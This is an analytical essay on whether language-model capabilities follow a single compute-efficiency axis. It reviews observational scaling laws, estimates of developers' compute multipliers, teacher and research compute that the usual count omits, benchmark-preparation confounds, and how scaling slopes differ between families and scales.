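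But a high R² is weak evidence when a family has only a few models. Nine of the 12 families have three to five models each, and a straight line has two adjustable numbers. Suppose a family has three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. If PC-1 rises by 1 at the first step and by 2 at the second, a straight line still has an R² of 0.96. If it rises by 3 at the second step instead, R² is still 0.92. Pythia and OPT, with eight models each, and Qwen1.5, with seven, provide stronger tests, and all three have R² values of 0.97 or more.

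The families' lines also reflect different kinds of scaling. Every Pythia model was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, so compute rises within that family only because the models get larger. The Falcon models were trained on between 0.35 and 3.5 trillion tokens, so both size and data vary. A family's slope therefore depends on both the quality of its recipe and how its developer divided extra compute between parameters and data. If the developer changed that division for the next model, the model could fall off the family's line even if nothing else changed.

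The fits are less regular for the smaller components. On PC-2, R² is at least 0.89 in eight families but below 0.5 in the other four. Falcon's R² is zero because its line is flat and so accounts for none of the variation. This is consistent with the equation, since a capability that compute doesn't affect has a slope of zero, but it makes compute little help in predicting where a Falcon model lies on that dimension.

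### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Equations with many adjustable numbers can fit existing models well, so Ruan and colleagues tested predictions. Their default cutoff was the training compute of Llama-2 7B. They fitted the equations to the 47 models at or below it and predicted the other 30. They ran PCA on only those 47 so that no information from the stronger models could leak into the components.

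Some of the tests used BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. When only about five models span several orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Pooling many model families fills in the gaps. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of the default and removing GSM8K from the predictors.

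They compared their method with a single S-curve fitted to training compute, which amounts to the strict single-axis claim. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the stronger models in percentage points, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

| Task | Training compute | PC-1 alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 4 |
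| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| GSM8K with chain-of-thought | 19 | 14 | 7 |

Three components predicted performance on every task here better than training compute did, usually by a factor of two or more. PC-1 alone was worse than compute at predicting word unscrambling and much worse on subtraction, even though it captures most of the variation in the benchmark table. The smaller components matter more for these tasks than their share of the variance suggests.

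Adding a fourth component usually made predictions worse, probably because the extra weight fitted noise in the weaker models. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because three worked best across most of their experiments. The errors in the last column are therefore somewhat lower than a forecaster would have achieved without seeing the results.

Compute predicted performance better than the three components in a few cases. With the default cutoff on three-digit subtraction, where most of the stronger models are nearly perfect, its typical error was 5 points, against 18 for the components. It also did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, when models used chain-of-thought (6 points against 10), but worse when they didn't (8 against 5). Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise, which would fit Owen's finding that overall scores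 are easier to predict from compute than individual tasks are.

The method can also predict the scores of models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues applied it to AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test whether a model can complete tasks that take many rounds of action. They left out the top 10% of models on each benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and predicted their scores from those of weaker models. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight on both benchmarks, so programming skill was especially useful for predicting success as an agent.

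These results rest on very few held-out models. When Ruan and colleagues held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. They could not test training compute as a predictor here because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not published those figures.

### The check on later models

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. These models provide a better test than the original split because nobody could have adjusted the number of components to suit them.

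The equations still predicted well when the new models were included. The typical error on the four BIG-Bench tasks was between 6 and 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 for predictions from training compute. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought, it was 8 points, compared with 21. Predictions for GSM8K with direct prompting were less accurate than before, but still more accurate than those from compute.

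They also fitted new equations, which they had not registered in advance, to predict scores on three harder benchmarks. The typical errors were 3 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 5 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard. Predictions from compute had typical errors of 5, 11 and 16 points, respectively.

The equations alone can't forecast what a planned model will do, because they require its scores on the standard benchmarks, and someone must train and test the model to get those. Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to stress that their predictions start from benchmark scores, not training compute. Someone who knows only that a company will use 10^26 FLOP to train its next model would also need that company's line in the compute equation, and would have to assume that the line continues.

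### What the predictions leave untested

The prediction tests support the benchmark and task equations. A few numbers computed from standard benchmarks predict scores on other tasks, and the same weights work for families with quite different training data. If families had large differences that the three components missed, the predictions for later families should have been much worse.

The tests provide almost no evidence about the compute equation, because compute never enters the predictions. The fitted formula predicts a model's score on the task from its benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues use compute only to choose which models to leave out and to convert the horizontal axis to Llama-2 FLOP. The formula would make the same predictions for the same models even if capabilities in every other family followed a curve instead of a line, or had no relation to compute. The evidence that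 families differ only in efficiency therefore comes from the within-family lines, most of which have three to five points.

The poor results for compute also count against the strict single-axis claim more than the adjusted one, because the compute curve ignored family and any difference in efficiency became a prediction error. Ruan and colleagues did not test a version with one compute multiplier per family, which would have been a fairer comparison. They did fit compute curves within single families, using Qwen1.5 for two tasks and OPT for two others, but each family gave accurate predictions on only one of its two tasks.

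Comparing benchmark scores with compute as predictors of task scores is also a little uneven. Benchmark scores and task scores both measure what a finished model can do, so a model trained on unusually good data will tend to do well on both. Compute is an input to training and contains no information about data quality. Benchmark scores predict task scores better, which shows that compute omits something important, but not whether adding one constant per family would be enough to account for it.

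Ruan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their method is for studying existing models and ways of using them, and it can't replace ordinary scaling laws when a developer is planning a training run. They tested mostly simple prompting, so the results may not carry over to models that receive further training or use much more computation for each answer. They have not shown that developers could improve a model by training it directly towards higher values on the components.

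They also assume that benchmark questions have not leaked into the training data. Leakage could raise a model's benchmark scores, and therefore its S, without raising its ability on new tasks. They also assume that all models in a family share one line, although a developer may use better data or a different training schedule for some sizes.

### Efficiency as a list of numbers

Ruan and colleagues describe θ_f as a family's compute efficiency, but θ_f is a vector. With three components, θ_f contains three slopes and ν_f contains three starting levels, so each family has six numbers, all of which can differ from those of other families.

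The adjusted single-axis claim allows much less. It gives each family one multiplier, m_f, and requires everything else to be the same:

S ≈ θ log(m_f × C) + ν

Under this equation, every family follows the same path through the space of capabilities, and a more efficient family is further along it for the same compute. For 21 families, the equation has 26 parameters (three shared slopes, three shared starting levels and 20 multipliers relative to the reference family), compared with 126 in the general form of the compute equation.

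As compute rises, PC-2 moves in opposite directions for the Pythia and Llama-2 families. PC-2 contrasts mathematics and programming with commonsense, and the individual benchmark scores show the same difference. From the smallest model to the largest, HellaSwag rises by 43 points and HumanEval by 12 in Pythia, compared with 10 and 17 points in Llama-2.

Some of this comes from the benchmarks rather than the recipes. Llama-2 7B already scores 78% on HellaSwag, which leaves little room to improve, while the Pythia models are mostly too weak to write working programs. The benchmark equation makes this worse because it uses raw scores, without the logit transform that straightens an S-curve. Two families could follow the same path and still appear to move in different directions because they cover different parts of it.

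Comparing models with similar amounts of compute reduces this problem. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly on program code, used 8.0 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much as Qwen1.5-7B. Putting both models' benchmark scores into the published equations gives the following ratios of Llama-2-equivalent to actual compute:

| Task | Qwen1.5-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
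| GSM8K, direct answers | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Qwen1.5-7B looks about twice as efficient as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the mathematics problems and somewhat less efficient on BIG-Bench Hard. The reversal comes mostly from HumanEval, which has by far the largest weight in both BIG-Bench Hard equations. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scores 48% on HumanEval and Qwen1.5-7B scores 35%. The efficiency ratios come from fitted weights rather than the models' actual scores on the tasks, so part of the reversal may be estimation error. Still, the equations allow the more efficient model to differ by task, which a single multiplier per family would rule out.

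## How much do developers and model families differ in compute efficiency?

The ratios for Qwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B describe one model each. Mertens and colleagues estimated efficiency for whole developers, in the same regression that gave the slope of 0.79, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether some companies have a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary methods or data that produce more capability from the same training compute. Their estimates range from about 2 to about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Some of these estimates can't be distinguished from no advantage, and the largest are probably due partly to compute that the usual count leaves out.

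### The regression

The equation has one term for each possible source of a model's score:

logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, corrected so that random guessing scores zero. The period effect covers improvements that all developers share, such as published methods. It has one value for each of three release periods, relative to the earliest, which ended in September 2023. The developer effect has one value for each of ten named companies and for each of three groups of other developers, which differ in the average compute of their models. The group with the least compute, "small developers", is the zero point. The residual is what remains for an individual model.

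As in the adjusted single-axis equation, a compute multiplier of M shifts the line by the slope times log10(M). Each developer effect therefore converts into a multiplier:

M = 10^(developer effect / 0.789)

For Microsoft, 1.407/0.789 is 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match a typical Microsoft model. For DeepSeek, 0.282/0.789 is 0.36, so the multiplier is only 2.3. Microsoft's effect would raise a model's score from 20% to about 50% with no extra compute.

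| Developer | Effect on the logit | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI (a Chinese start-up) | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
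| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The effects for DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are all well below that, and Meta's is significant only at the 10% level. OpenAI's 95% range runs from about one-fifth as efficient as small developers to more than 500 times as efficient.

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are wide because their models used far more compute than small developers' models. Comparing the two groups means extending the regression slope across several orders of magnitude of compute, and that slope has a standard error of 0.192. The slope is also used to convert effects to compute multipliers, so Microsoft's multiplier would be 27 if the slope were one standard error higher and about 230 if it were one standard error lower.

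The reported standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are too small. Mertens and colleagues clustered them by developer, which allows models from the same developer to share errors. But each named developer also has its own constant, which makes its residuals average exactly zero, so the scatter among its models drops out of the calculation. The ten named developers have 122 models in total, or about twelve each. With twelve models, the scatter that the study reports would by itself produce a standard error of about 0.14. Both effects would still be far above zero, but the multipliers are less precise than they seem.

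The baseline group of "small developers" is another difficulty. The dataset comes mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose 770 entries consist of 211 base models and their adaptations. Nearly all the adaptations inherit the base model's token count. Since the named developers contribute only 122 entries, most of the adaptations must come from other people. A "small developer" here is probably often someone who fine-tuned a model that Meta or Alibaba had trained. A multiplier relative to that group therefore mixes efficiency in the original training with skill at fine-tuning.

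Ratios between named developers avoid this problem because the baseline cancels out. On the published coefficients, Microsoft is about 13 times as efficient as Meta, and OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the 122 models from named developers, the coefficients gave ratios of 17 and 1.8. The developer effects changed little when they used quarterly periods or a smooth time trend instead of the three periods. The large differences between some developers therefore don't depend on the baseline or on how time is modelled, but they could still reflect errors in the compute figures.

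### Differences within a developer

Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in logits by adding compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each improved the fit. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, developer for about 14% and period for about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the named developers alone, compute's share rises to 45% and the model-specific share falls to 36%.

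Models differ widely in compute efficiency even after the regression accounts for who made each one and when. Among models from the named developers, one at the 90th percentile of the residuals gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between Microsoft and small developers. Possible causes include differences in data, specialisation and fine-tuning, and errors in the compute figures.

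However, a developer is a broader category than a model family. Meta's entries can include several generations of Llama, each with its own recipe, and a single developer effect averages over them. Ruan and colleagues found that models within one family lie close to a straight line on PC-1, so much of the 41-fold spread probably comes from differences between a developer's families and between adaptations of the same base model.

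This spread is compatible with the adjusted single-axis claim, which allows one multiplier per family, but it makes the claim less useful for forecasting. If OpenAI's multiplier were similar across families, a forecaster could apply it to OpenAI's next family before it was trained. With a spread this large, a forecaster may have to wait for the new family's benchmark scores to learn its multiplier, which leaves less to forecast.

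### Why compute can still dominate at the frontier

The best model in the earliest period, Llama-2 70B, scored 30% after correction for guessing, and the best in the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues used their equation to divide the rise in the logit between these two models into its sources. They did the same for the smallest model from a named developer that scored at least 15%, which was Google's Flan-UL2 in the earliest period and Nvidia's Minitron 4B in the latest.

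| Source of the change in logit | Best model: Llama-2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

On these figures, compute more than accounts for the improvement at the frontier. This is compatible with a 60-fold multiplier for two reasons. First, the study estimates that the best model's compute rose about 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9 to the logit, whereas a 60-fold multiplier adds 1.4. Second, the 60-fold gap is between small developers and Microsoft or Nvidia, none of which made the top model in either period. Meta and OpenAI made the top models, and they differ by a factor of only about two, so the change of developer adds just 0.3. Among small models, compute fell by a factor of 50 while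 the score held steady, so developer effects and shared progress offset the loss of compute.

Mertens and colleagues also estimate that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, or more exactly 77% for Llama-2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the baseline from which compute's contribution is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, which is enough for only a tiny model. A baseline of 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%. The changes in the table are more informative because they don't depend on the baseline.

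The changes still depend on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. For 16 closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates in the *Models Table*, a catalogue on LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain but knew of no other source. The catalogue lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters, and they put its training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6).

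The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5. A page of technical notes called *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI system architect who described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of the study's figure. With the same slope, compute would then contribute 1.9 of the 2.5 rise, which still makes it the largest source. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency (the −1.3 in the table) would disappear.

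As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 closed models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model in the latest period, with a score of 73%, and they again conclude that compute is the main driver. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and only about 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters are active for each token. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is roughly what the rule of thumb gives for all the parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-nineteenth as much.

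On the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama-2 70B. The two scores imply a rise of 1.8 in the logit, and compute would account for about 0.5 of it. (The components in the study's table for this comparison add up to 1.2, but the table gives the total as 2.5.) This check therefore doesn't support the conclusion that compute dominates at the frontier. DeepSeek's multiplier, the lowest of the ten, is probably too low for the same reason.

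Errors like these also affect the estimates for other developers. If the compute figures for the most capable models are too high, the fitted slope is likely to be too shallow, and dividing by a shallower slope makes a given developer effect look like a larger compute multiplier.

Epoch AI's figures don't always solve the problem, because it inferred some of them, including the one for Claude 3 Opus, from benchmark scores.

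### Compute that the usual count leaves out

Even an accurate figure for a model's training compute can omit much of the compute behind its abilities. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on textbook-like material written by a larger model. When Ruan and colleagues plotted PC-1 against training compute, most models followed a common trend, but Phi was a clear outlier and looked unusually efficient. They suggest this is because Phi's total doesn't include the compute used to generate its training data.

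How much this explains depends on the size of the model that wrote the data. Writing a token takes one forward pass, which is two operations per parameter of the writer. Training on that token takes the usual six operations per parameter of the student, each time the student sees it. Suppose the writer has 100 times as many parameters as the student, and the student sees each token five times. Per student parameter, writing the token then takes 200 operations and training on it takes 30. Counting both gives nearly eight times the compute of training alone, which would account for about half of a 60-fold multiplier on a log scale. Including the writer's own training would add far more.

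The omission is easier to measure for Nvidia. The study counts 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B, which corresponds to about 0.1 trillion training tokens. Nvidia made the model by removing most of the parameters from a 15-billion-parameter model, which it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and retraining the rest on those 0.1 trillion tokens with the original model as the teacher. Training the original took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute counted for Minitron and almost six times Flan-UL2's. Including that compute eliminates Minitron's 50-fold compute advantage over Flan-UL2.

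Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. Nvidia can derive many small models from one large one, and for a company that already owns the large model, Minitron takes little extra compute. But Nvidia's multiplier greatly overstates what 10^21.4 FLOP can achieve without an existing large model. The single-axis claims require counting the teacher's compute, because they treat training compute as what determines a model's capability. A multiplier that is high because it leaves out the teacher's compute also can't grow indefinitely, since at some point the developer has to train a better teacher.

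The usual count also omits research compute. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A developer that runs more experiments may find a better training method, and its final model will then look more efficient. That improvement is real, and other developers who learned the method could use it without repeating the experiments. Research compute therefore goes toward discovering an efficient method, unlike the compute behind a teacher model, which goes into the student's training itself.

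### Preparation for the test

Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training a model on tasks of the same kind. A model that has seen many multiple-choice questions gets better at the format, even if none of them appear in the test. If one developer trains on more of this material than another, its models will look more compute-efficient on that benchmark.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting practices such as adding instruction data to the main training run around then. With compute held fixed, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

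They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with the original training. Afterwards, the newer and older models differed by only half a point on each benchmark, well within what chance could produce. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

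Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems might teach models mathematics as well as familiarity with the test, and so hide real differences between them. Another experiment largely answers this objection for MMLU, because it involved no fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, instead of having it choose from lettered options. The newer models' lead on MMLU then fell from 7 points to less than 1.

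Newer and older models did equally well on the usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC (the school science test), which don't list the options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the reverse change, rewriting both as multiple-choice tests, the newer models led by 11 and 12 points. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill with multiple choice rather than greater knowledge. There is no equivalent test for GSM8K, so the objection is stronger there.

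Before the extra task-specific training, Qwen1.5 outperformed both Llama-2 and Pythia at the same compute, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterward, all three families followed similar trends on both benchmarks. The observational equations gave Qwen1.5-7B a two- to threefold advantage over Llama-2 on GSM8K, but the similar trends suggest that much of that advantage came from preparation for the benchmark.

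Giving each model the same practice also made compute a much better predictor of scores. Among the models from before November 2023, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before this training and 95% after each model had trained on 64,000 practice questions. On GSM8K, the figure rose from 52% to 86% after training on 320,000 practice problems. This is some of the best evidence for the strict single-axis claim, because the lines have no separate term for each family. But it covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the 56 models include no Phi or Nvidia models.

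The results are less clear-cut for MMLU-Pro, the benchmark behind the developer multipliers. Preparation reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4, which was still statistically significant. However, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options, preparation reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. Preparation seems to explain between a third and two-thirds of the lead on MMLU-Pro, and possibly more with better practice material.

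This casts some doubt on the period effect that Mertens and colleagues estimated. They calculated that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective by the latest period, but the effect was already that large in the middle period, which began in October 2023. Steady improvement in algorithms would look more gradual, while an industry-wide change in training in late 2023 would produce such a jump. Part of the 7.5-fold gain may therefore come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Developer effects could also partly reflect such practice if some companies prepared their models more than others, but nobody has repeated the 809-model regression with equally prepared models.

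When every model is fine-tuned on the same data, the result can depend on which data is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points with the choice of fine-tuning dataset. They used reinforcement learning instead. They trained each model first on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. The result varied by less than a point depending on which solved problem they used.

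They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, and to versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results at the 7B size, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. That lead almost vanished after every model had the same practice. However, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead. Distillation therefore seems to add ability that practice on the test doesn't.

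## Does a family's efficiency advantage hold at every scale?

The developer regression gives each company one multiplier, whether its models used 10^21 or 10^26 FLOP. This is appropriate only if an advantage measured on small models also holds for large ones.

### The condition for a constant multiplier

Take a single capability factor S and two families, f and g, each with its own line:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f  and  S = θ_g log C + ν_g

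Logarithms here are to base 10. Suppose family f trains a model with compute C. To match it, family g needs M times as much, where M satisfies:

θ_g log(M × C) + ν_g = θ_f log C + ν_f

Solving for M gives:

log M = [(θ_f − θ_g) log C + ν_f − ν_g] / θ_g

If the slopes are equal, the term containing C disappears and M is a constant. If they differ, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies M by 10^(θ_f/θ_g − 1). Small differences in slope change M little over a short range of compute. If f's slope is 10% higher than g's, M grows by a factor of 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute, and by 2.5 over four orders of magnitude. If f's slope is 50% higher, those factors become 3.2 and 100.

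The efficiency ranking of two families can also reverse as scale changes. In an invented example, S is the logit of a benchmark score. Family f has a slope of 0.9 and a starting level of −20.7, and family g has a slope of 0.6 and a starting level of −13.8.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score of f | Score of g | f's multiplier relative to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 14% | 23% | 0.1 |
| 10^22 | 29% | 35% | 0.32 |
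| 10^23 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 10^24 | 71% | 65% | 3.2 |
| 10^25 | 86% | 77% | 10 |

Someone who tested both families at 10^22 FLOP would conclude that g is about three times as efficient as f, but at 10^25 FLOP, f is ten times as efficient as g. Even at one level of compute, the ratio depends on which model has to be matched. Family g needs ten times the compute to match f's 10^25 FLOP model, but f can match g's 10^25 FLOP model with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of only 4.6.

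The multiplier is constant as long as every family follows the same curve, shifted left or right. The curve doesn't have to be a straight line, so the gains from compute can shrink as models improve. A low slope is therefore evidence against a constant multiplier only if other families have a higher slope at the same level of capability.

### The Llama slopes

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated slopes for three generations of Llama, with four models in each, on the capability scale behind the ECI to measure algorithmic progress. Their equation is capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the slope and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. With k fixed, they calculated b for each model and measured how much it rose per year among the most capable models (Δb). The compute needed for a given capability then falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) each year.

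Because k is the slope of capability against the natural log of compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds 2.303 × k to capability. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 1.05 on this scale.

| Family | Slope k | Gain from tenfold compute | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
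| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

A lower slope raises the estimate of algorithmic progress. Compute then accounts for less of each year's improvement, which leaves more for algorithms, and each unit of capability is equivalent to more compute. As a result, lowering the slope by 40% raises the estimated yearly gain from fourfold to twentyfold. The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they leave out the error in k, which is estimated from only four models.

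If the slopes for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were both right and held at the same capability levels, Llama 3.1's multiplier relative to Llama 2 would fall by 60% with every tenfold increase in compute. But Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. Distillation could explain it, since distilling a family's small models makes them look more efficient and flattens the line. But as far as the researchers know, Meta didn't distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models, and they kept the family in the analysis because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

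The Llama 3.1 models are also more capable than the earlier ones, so their low slope could come from a curve that flattens for every family, which would be compatible with a constant multiplier. When Ho, Denain and colleagues allowed distilled models into the data, they added Qwen 2.5, which has a slope of 0.15. When they fitted one line to all models with known compute, k was 0.22, higher than in any single family. They expected this bias, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a pooled fit attributes the gains from both to compute.

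Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a slope. For each of ten overlapping capability bands, they measured how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The yearly reductions ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They were greatest in the middle bands and only 2× in the top two, whereas they should tend to be greater in the higher bands if newer methods helped more at larger scales. But each band contained only 6 to 12 models, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also fits a separate trend at each capability level, using scores from Artificial Analysis. Its headline figure is an average with subjective weights, and different weights would change it.

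### Slopes for smaller and larger models

Mertens and colleagues found a smaller slope among larger models. They split the 122 models from named developers at the median compute and fitted their regression to each half. Among the 61 smaller models, ten times the compute added 1.096 to the logit of the MMLU-Pro score (standard error 0.240). Among the 61 larger ones, it added 0.467 (standard error 0.116). From a starting score of 50%, that increase in compute would raise a small model to 75% and a large one to 61%.

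The difference between the slopes is about 2.4 times its standard error, if the errors in the two halves are independent. That ratio is probably too high, because the standard errors are clustered by developer, with only seven developers in the lower half and ten in the upper, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small with so few groups.

If the difference in slopes is real, it changes the developer multipliers. An advantage of 0.5 on the logit scale is equivalent to 2.9 times the compute at the steeper slope and 12 times at the shallower one. The main regression uses a single slope of 0.789, at which the same advantage is equivalent to 4.3 times the compute.

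Several things other than diminishing returns could produce the pattern. One is saturation, if errors in the answer key put the real ceiling below 100%. With a ceiling of 90%, a model whose true logit rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute would appear to gain 0.69 as its score went from 66% to 79%, and 0.45 as it went from 79% to 86%. That could explain much of the drop among the very best models, but not the low slope across the whole upper half, since the best score in the data is 85%. The correction for guessing can also make the lower half look steep, because the difference between corrected scores of 1% and 4% is 1.4 on the logit scale, so a few weak models can raise the slope.

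Selection may also contribute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear only in the upper half, so the two slopes come from partly different companies. Developers also often follow a large model with a smaller one that uses better methods, which can make compute seem to matter less than it does. The regression can't fully correct for this because its release periods last six months or more.

Errors in the compute figures also flatten a slope, and they are worst among the large closed models. Random errors could explain the whole drop from 1.096 to 0.467 only if they varied slightly more than true compute does within a developer and period, which seems too much. But the study probably also overestimates compute for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which would flatten the slope further.

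The two slopes are therefore weak evidence about differences between families. A single straight line fits large and small models poorly, but a curve shared by all families or inaccurate compute figures would produce the same poor fit. A direct test would estimate a separate slope for each developer, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models to do this.

The estimated slope was 0.64 in the earliest period, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.80 in the latest, but neither increase was statistically significant. The test can't rule out important changes, because the 95% interval for the increase in the latest period runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. If the slope did rise from 0.64 to 0.80, the advantage of the newer methods would grow by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of ten over four orders of magnitude.

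### Controlled experiments

Training models specifically for the comparison avoids most of these problems, because the researchers know the compute exactly and can change one thing at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with LSTMs and Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. LSTMs read text one token at a time and were the leading design for language models before 2017. Transformers replaced them and underlie nearly all current language models. The researchers trained both on the same web text, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each design.

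They measured loss rather than benchmark scores. After they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. These exponents are the slopes of two straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the formula for M applies. The Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4 each time its compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If extended to lower compute, the fitted lines cross near 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest amount in the fit. Below that point, the LSTM would be the more efficient design.

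The advantage from most other improvements depended less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer without four of the refinements adopted since 2017, and its exponent was 0.089. The modern Transformer's exponent is close enough to this that its advantage grows by only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, or about 50% over four orders of magnitude. This comparison is more relevant to current model families, which are nearly all Transformers and differ mostly in smaller ways. For such differences, a constant multiplier is a good approximation.

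How a developer divides compute between parameters and data can also change the slope. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, if the newer rule is correct, following the older one wastes a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. Their formula gives a factor of about 7 at 10^23 FLOP and nearly 50 at 10^25. Two developers with identical algorithms and data could therefore have quite different slopes because they scale their models differently.

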